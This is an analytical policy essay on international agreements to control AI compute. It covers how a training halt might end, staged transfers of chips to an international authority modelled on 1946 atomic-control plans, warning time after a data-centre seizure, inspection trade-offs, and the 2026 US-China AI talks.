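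The proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources addresses who decides earlier than the other plans do. It would begin with decision rules like those of the European Coal and Steel Community. For AI compute, negotiators would have to choose what happens to a training limit when members cannot agree to change it. They could also let the agency give notice when it was ready for its next function, as the Community's High Authority did. The agency could then complete a stage without asking each government again, but it would be certifying its own readiness.

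### How a halt would end

A standards body can keep updating its rules indefinitely, but an agreement that stops the most advanced training has to address when that training may resume. The proposals differ on how much of this should be specified in the agreement's text.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration and leave most of the decision about when to lift its restrictions to the governing body. They suggest that governments might lift them once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the next systems. World leaders could add conditions of their own, for example on unemployment, and the exact list remains open to debate.

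The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes slowing research so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Aguirre's plan sets neither a date nor a detailed test, and lets the agency raise its limit when it judges this safe. He gives provable guarantees of safety as an example of the standard the agency might apply.

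A fixed end date lets everyone plan ahead, including data-centre owners with long leases. Governments may also grant unusual powers more easily if they expect them to lapse, as they did with European steel. But the controls end on that date whether or not anyone is ready. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. They would prepare for a long halt because leaders can shorten it if the problem proves easier than expected. Extending a halt that is about to expire would require a new agreement when developers were most eager to resume.

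A written test would avoid both an arbitrary date and an open-ended promise like the one the United States made in 1946 to disarm eventually. But scientists do not yet agree on what evidence would show that a superintelligent system was safe. A test written in 2026 might measure the wrong thing, and developers would have a strong incentive to build systems that passed it.

Leaving the decision to a council that needs consensus creates a different problem. Either the United States or China could keep the halt in force indefinitely, even for reasons unrelated to safety, such as holding back a rival's companies. The other members could only complain at a review conference every three years. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision about pace to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of governments and AI companies. Such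 an assembly would have a better claim to speak for the countries outside the council, but the United States and China would still have to agree to obey it.

Deadlock would also erode the original bargain, because better algorithms would weaken any limit that the council could not agree to tighten. The agreement can leave the scientific test open, but it should at least settle who applies the test and what happens if they disagree. If the limits lapse unless the members renew them, each power can end the halt by refusing, whereas if the limits continue until the members lift them, each can prolong it. Someone who thinks a mistake could cause human extinction will prefer limits that continue by default, but a government that fears giving up its industry permanently is more likely to sign if they lapse by default. Negotiators might combine the two rules by letting the limits continue automatically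 for a fixed number of years, long enough to cover several reviews, and then requiring a new vote.

### The case for moving quickly to full control

The strongest reason for speed is arithmetic. Suppose that the first three stages of the plan by Scher and colleagues took a year each. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model threefold a year, the stock at the start of Stage Four would be worth

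2.6^3 × 3^3 ≈ 475

times as much for training as it is today. The authority would have about 18 times as much computing power to supervise, and each chip would be 27 times as useful to a violator. Both trends could slow, and training is not the only use of chips, but a leisurely schedule would clearly make the later stages harder.

Scher and colleagues add that an agreement has to be in place before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once someone has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe when it runs, the authority has to control the use of chips as well as training, which requires more intrusive checks. They also think that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments may build them as they realise what is at stake.

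Full control could be simpler to supervise than partial control. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three models for governing AI: preventing its spread, verifying limits on it, and giving an international body a monopoly. They found that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued in 1946 that if only an international authority could do dangerous atomic work, any national attempt at it would be a warning sign. The same reasoning applies to training runs reserved for an international body.

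Adopting an agreement quickly would not supply the missing verification technology. If the agreement took effect before verification methods worked, inspectors would either accept weak evidence or shut down much of the world's commercial computing. Either outcome could threaten the authority's survival in its first year. Governments could shorten the wait for these methods by funding the engineering now, which does not require a treaty.

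### The case for stopping at a modest stage

Supporters of a smaller step base their proposals on what the United States and China will accept. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September that the two countries agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself, modelled on the Cold War agreements that capped missiles. President Trump refused a slowdown and later rejected global rules at a summit in Shenzhen, but then spoke of common guardrails with China, according to Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the two governments' dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and considers even agreed red lines too ambitious for the next phase of talks.

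Some critics doubt that stronger controls would work even if governments wanted them. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that data, algorithms, compute and talent are spread across the world economy, and that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. The point about models is fair, and so is the reminder that SMIC made advanced chips for Huawei despite American controls. The claim that compute is widely spread is less convincing, since one company makes nearly all AI chips and five companies own most of them.

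Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, although they expect power to be more concentrated if a single company or state builds superintelligence first. A body that only sets standards and publishes lists would have much less power to abuse. If the danger turned out to be smaller than feared, such a body would also have cost far less.

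The drawback of starting with a modest institution is that its powers do not grow automatically. The IAEA gained broader routine access only after decades and the discoveries in Iraq. A small body can move fast after a shock, as FATF did when it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI standards body could use a crisis in the same way, but only if there were time to react and the information needed for stronger controls already existed.

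Collecting that information is the riskiest part of a compute agreement to postpone, because governments can grant new powers later but cannot easily trace chips that nobody recorded. A standards body like Trager's could require its members to keep chip registers from the outset. It could check from public laws that members had created the registers, but not that the entries were true. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that it was too early to choose among their three models but that some steps would be useful under all of them. A record of who holds the chips would help a club of exporters, inspectors and an international monopoly, and a government that later rejected all three would still know more about its own industry.

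## What keeps each side in during the transfer

A chip register is an easy first step because no hardware changes hands. Later steps are riskier. The United States gives up part of its lead when American companies hand data centres to an authority, and China can no longer rely on American uncertainty about its undeclared chips after inspectors have counted them. A government that withdraws at that point keeps whatever it has learned, and the other may be worse off than if the transfer had never begun.

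Arms control specialists call it a breakout when a state leaves an agreement, openly or secretly, and uses the inputs for what the agreement forbids. Warning time is the time between detecting the breakout and its first dangerous result.

### The arithmetic of small steps

The economist Thomas Schelling described the basic remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first can foresee that the other will be tempted to keep the money, so perhaps neither pays. If they split the million into a series of small contributions, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a small sum.

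The same logic applies to chips. Suppose that a state could gain 100 by grabbing everything at stake, and that continued cooperation is worth 30 to it, in arbitrary units. A cheater gains whatever is at stake in the current step but loses the future cooperation, so it compares the two:

one transfer of 100: 100 > 30, so cheating pays

ten transfers of 10: 10 < 30, so cheating does not pay

Four transfers of 25 would also pass this test. Ten transfers leave more room for error, which matters because neither government knows how much the other values the agreement.

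The result holds only if states still benefit from cooperating after the last step. If the benefits ended with the tenth transfer, a state would lose nothing by cheating on that transfer. Its partner would expect this, so the promise of a tenth step would give neither state a reason to comply at the ninth, and the same reasoning would undermine every step back to the first. The authority must therefore still provide something members want after the handover is complete, such as new chips or reliable information about each other's training runs.

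Later economists studied how such exchanges develop. Joel Watson's "Starting Small and Renegotiation" (1999) models partners who are unsure of each other's motives, so they begin with low stakes and raise them as trust grows. Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas's "Gradualism and Irreversibility" (2002) models steps that nobody can take back. The only punishment for a cheater is to withhold further steps, and this threat weakens as fewer steps remain. When the payoffs change smoothly, cooperation grows gradually but stops short of the level that would be best for both sides, however patient they are. Disclosing a secret is also irreversible, so a compute agreement would need some benefit that members can withdraw from a cheater at any time.

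Small steps also show less about a state's intentions than Dean Acheson hoped in 1946, when he saw the first stage of atomic control as a test of good faith. A state that plans to cheat for a gain of 100 has no reason to reveal itself for a gain of 10. Its good behaviour in the early steps shows that it had too little to gain from cheating at the time. So the later steps must stay small too, even after years without a violation.

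With chips, the gain from cheating can grow with each step, because a government can send soldiers to retake data centres it handed over earlier. If all of them are still on its territory, it can gain 30 after the third transfer and 40 after the fourth, even though each transfer was only 10. From the fourth transfer onward, it then gains more by cheating than by cooperating. Small steps therefore protect the other side only if something else limits what a government can retake or use.

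Growth in the stock of chips is another problem. If the authority takes over a tenth of the world's chips at each step, and the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, a step worth 10 at the start is worth 26 a year later and 68 after two years. If the value of cooperation stayed at 30, the temptation would exceed it after about 14 months. Negotiators could define the steps as fixed amounts of computing power instead, but the transfer would then need more steps as the stock grew.

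The two sides' steps do not have to be equal. If the shares of past sales still hold and the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents, the United States has some 36 million and China 5 million. If each side gave up 500,000 per step, China would have none left after ten steps, while the United States would still have 31 million. If each gave up 10 percent per step, the United States would give up about seven times as many chips as China. Either formula can work if each step is small compared with what the side taking it would lose if cooperation ended.

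### Balance and warning in 1946

The planners of 1946 wanted to spread plants among nations in a "strategic balance", so that a seizure would give no country a lead. They also relied on the time a state would need to make a bomb after seizing a plant, since the consultants did not want the Authority to keep any finished bombs. Wu describes how one member of the drafting group imagined a breakout in "Ruritania", a fictional country whose ruler sends soldiers to remove the Authority's multinational staff from a nuclear plant. The ruler has the necessary scientists but still needs about a year to produce a bomb. In the meantime, the other members get no satisfactory explanation of what has happened to their inspectors, so they go to war with conventional weapons, bombing the plant first.

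The consultants' estimate of a year was for building enough bombs to pose a significant threat, and a first bomb might have come sooner. Baruch doubted the world would have a year's warning. He put it at no more than "3 months to a year" and thought new technology could shorten it. Wu could not establish where Baruch's lower figure came from.

The strategic balance also had a weakness, because it would exist only at the end of the transfer. Until then the plants would stay in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presents this as a reassurance to Americans and mentions that the country could take over the available facilities to prepare for atomic war. That would have alarmed the Soviet Union, since the United States already had bombs and could have taken back the plants at any time. A year's warning would have protected the United States from a Soviet breakout but given the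 Soviet Union almost no protection from an American one.

### How much warning a data centre would give

A data centre needs far less conversion than a nuclear plant. Suppose that a government seizes a site with 100,000 H100s, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

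The table gives the times for other sites at the same speed per chip.

| Seized H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

These times assume that the code, data and staff are ready. A government could have prepared them secretly, and a site that was already training models lawfully would have much of what it needed. A government that occupied a foreign company's building without such preparation might lose weeks to sabotage, missing passwords and engineers who refused to work.

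If the seized site already holds a finished model, the government may not need a training run. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. Even if the 100,000 chips worked at a tenth of the speed assumed for training, they would produce 20 million tokens per second, enough to run 400,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens per second each. The copies could begin work on cyberattacks or AI research on the first day, so the warning time for this kind of breakout is close to zero.

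The authority could still recreate a year's warning for the training run by limiting how many chips each state could seize. At the assumed speed, 10^26 FLOP takes a year on about 7,900 H100s. But the world has roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, so keeping each country's share that small would require more than 6,000 host countries.

The chips could still be distributed among countries so that no state would gain much on its rivals by seizing those on its territory. But to reduce its stock to China's 5 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have to send 31 million abroad, enough to fill 21 data centres the size of Colossus 2 in Memphis. The host countries would need enough electricity to run them, and both powers would have to trust the hosts. China would be unlikely to consider chips in Britain or Canada beyond the reach of the United States.

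The authority might do better to make the chips useless to whoever seizes them. If each chip stopped unless it received a new permission every week, and no government could issue that permission alone, whoever seized the chips could use them for at most a week. This would be a technical version of the strategic balance, protecting China from an American seizure and the United States from a Chinese one. It depends on locks that can withstand a state with physical possession of the chips, and engineers can't yet build them. Until they can, the authority could keep the most capable models away from the largest sites, although their owners make money by running them there.

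The response to a seizure would also have to be faster than the one planned for Ruritania. If governments took two weeks to agree that a violation had occurred, they would use up half the warning time for the 10^26 FLOP run. Bombing the building would risk war between nuclear powers, whereas the 1946 planners had imagined a violator with no atomic bombs.

### Baruch's penalties and the veto

Baruch thought a warning was worth little unless punishment was certain to follow. The consultants had left punishment out of their plan, although they expected a serious violation would probably lead to war. James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, had advised them that sanctions were a matter for the UN Security Council. When Baruch proposed penalties at a meeting with the consultants and the committee, they opposed him unanimously. Lilienthal conceded that the plan was only a warning device,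 but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable.

Baruch then asked the American military chiefs about the control plan. According to Wu, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz supported them. Their views played no part in President Truman's decision to approve penalties and a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them.

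The rule reversed the American position on the veto. During the negotiations over the UN Charter, American experts had looked for ways to let the Council override a permanent member on security questions. They gave up because their government would not let others order American forces into action without its consent. Baruch argued in a June 1946 speech that the atomic bomb justified an exception because it "does not wait upon debate" and delay might be fatal.

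Wu suggests other motives. American officials expected most violations to come from the Soviet Union or its allies, and Moscow had already used its veto often. Baruch had wanted to propose abolishing all major weapons. After Secretary of State Byrnes refused, Baruch may have wanted the atomic agreement to be as strict as possible.

An American memorandum listed the acts that would count as serious threats to peace, including illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants, interfering with the Authority's work, and running a dangerous project without a licence. The memorandum argued that the rule did not weaken the veto in general, because states would accept it freely and for atomic energy only. Gromyko replied in July that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the great powers.

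Soviet consent to the rule on the veto would probably have added little to American security. The final penalty for a great power was war, and no vote could make such a war safe or certain. A state also didn't need a vote to defend itself. The same memorandum cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence after an armed attack, and suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some preparations for an atomic attack. An agreed list of violations would have saved time in a crisis even without the veto rule.

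The quarrel also let the Soviet Union reject the plan without discussing inspection. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu uses, thought Baruch had given Moscow a chance to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". In 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed that the control body take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Negotiators could have asked which cases it meant, and the talks might have moved from the Security Council's veto to the less sensitive question of the control body's own powers, but the United States held to its original demand.

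An agreement on AI compute could reduce the problem by tying penalties to events that everyone can observe, such as the expulsion of inspectors. Chip suppliers would then stop deliveries automatically, without a vote that the accused could block. But stopping deliveries would not interrupt a 29-day training run on chips the violator already has. Automatic penalties could also fall on a country because of a broken sensor or a misunderstanding, so the parties would need a short period for explanations, which would use up some of the warning time.

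### Three inspections or seven

Violations are usually less obvious than soldiers at a plant. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. As War on the Rocks recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept.

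Suppose a country has 100 unexplained tremors in a year and ten of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test, three visits give them a 27 percent chance of finding at least one, and seven visits a 53 percent chance. If only one tremor is a test, the chances are 3 and 7 percent. Whether seven visits are enough therefore depends on how many secret tests would matter and how much a government fears being caught.

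The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise of five inspections would not necessarily have produced an agreement. Later that year they banned all tests except underground ones, which required intrusive inspection. The partial ban was still worth something, and it shows that failing to agree on the hardest part need not prevent agreement on the rest. For AI, the equivalent might be to agree on counting chips and leave supervising their use for later.

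Inspections could also help spies. Vaynman and another political scientist, Andrew Coe, argue that this is why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. The state that is behind in a technological race has particular reason to worry, because inspections may reveal how far behind it is.

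War on the Rocks applies this to data centres. Even summary reports of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. An intelligence agency could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. It could also store them and use better AI to learn more from them years later. A government therefore can't know how much it is revealing when it submits figures that look harmless today.

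War on the Rocks proposes that any monitoring system meet a requirement it calls "filterability". The system should separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Nobody has shown that this is possible for advanced AI when the opponent is a state. Until someone does, short trials at a few sites would limit the damage from a mistake. The parties could stop if a trial revealed more than they expected, but each would keep what it had already learned.

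### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China held the first AI dialogue under the mechanism they use for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. A few days later, President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Washington.

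At the summit, the governments made two small agreements on AI, to hold regular talks about its risks and benefits and to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name for it. The quoted passages do not define an incident or limit chips or training.

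Trump ruled out a slowdown, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop US progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, adding that some people said two. He also refused to share more, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

On 10 November, Bessent described a slightly broader agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the talks should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Exchanging testing methods could be a useful small step, because a country can share a method without revealing how its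 best models performed.

Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They announced no major breakthrough, but China's summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

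The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said no major military operation should start without a person involved. The two standards differ, because many military decisions are not major operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

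Trump's own remarks that week were mixed. He rejected global rules but promised "joint guardrails" with China. He said that both presidents wanted moderate safety rules, but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

The governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Xi should meet Trump again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

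Because this AI dialogue is tied to the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt both. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that in late November China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January. The day after China announced the extension, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20 percent on Chinese goods. Acheson feared in 1946 that unrelated crises like this could end atomic control partway through.

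The truce shows how two rivals can cooperate without much trust. China has only suspended the ban, and its general export licensing remains in force. Each renewal is short, so neither side risks much by agreeing, and each can respond to bad behaviour within weeks. Governments could exchange chip figures in the same way, with each side's monthly report depending on the other's last one. But they could not move data centres back and forth every two months, and companies could hardly plan around rules that might disappear so soon.

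Beijing also has reason to distrust American calls for restraint. In The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic combines his proposal to pace AI development with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal partly by its effect on competition. He considers incident reports, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups the most practical subjects for early cooperation. Such agents and misuse threaten both countries, and cooperation on all three subjects need not reveal how many chips either country has.

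### Whether a leader ever has reason to begin

The consultants of 1946 expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway, which gave the United States a reason to share control. It could use the remaining time to obtain a system that would still protect it afterwards. Trump estimates that the American lead in AI is two years at most, so by the same argument the United States now has even less time to make a good bargain.

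The argument fails if the leader expects to win permanently. War on the Rocks explains that early warning of each other's progress is attractive when neither country can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If a large enough lead brings lasting dominance, the follower still wants warning but the leader has no reason to give it. Trump's remark that the winner of the AI race "wins" suggests he believes the lead could last, even though he thinks it is narrow.

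Suppose lasting dominance is worth 100 to the leader and the agreement is worth 30. If racing brings dominance with probability p and otherwise nothing, its expected value is 100p, so the leader should prefer the agreement when p is below 30 percent. At 50 percent it should keep racing, and dividing the transfer into smaller steps wouldn't change that, because smaller steps only make it safer to carry out a bargain that both sides already want.

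Danger from the technology itself can make the agreement a better choice than racing. Suppose that a race also carries a chance q of a disaster worth −1,000 to the leader, and that the agreement would prevent it. With a 50 percent chance of dominance, racing is worth 50 − 1,000q, and the agreement is better if q is above 2 percent. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning explains why people who agree about China can disagree completely about an agreement, since someone who puts the risk of disaster at 10 percent would accept poor terms and someone who puts it near zero would refuse good ones.

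Domestic regulation would not be enough for the leading country if it expected its rival to reach the same dangerous technology later, or if it could not hold back its own companies while foreign competitors advanced. Both conditions seem plausible when the lead is only a year or two.

On current evidence, the American government has reason to begin with steps that require few concessions and give it some information about China, such as incident reports or an exchange of chip records. China has reason to accept them if it gets comparable information or some relief from export controls in return. The American government would transfer actual control over chips only if it doubted that it could win the AI race, or feared the technology more than it does now. That doubt may come only when China has nearly caught up, and by then the United States would have less to offer in exchange for inspections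 in China.
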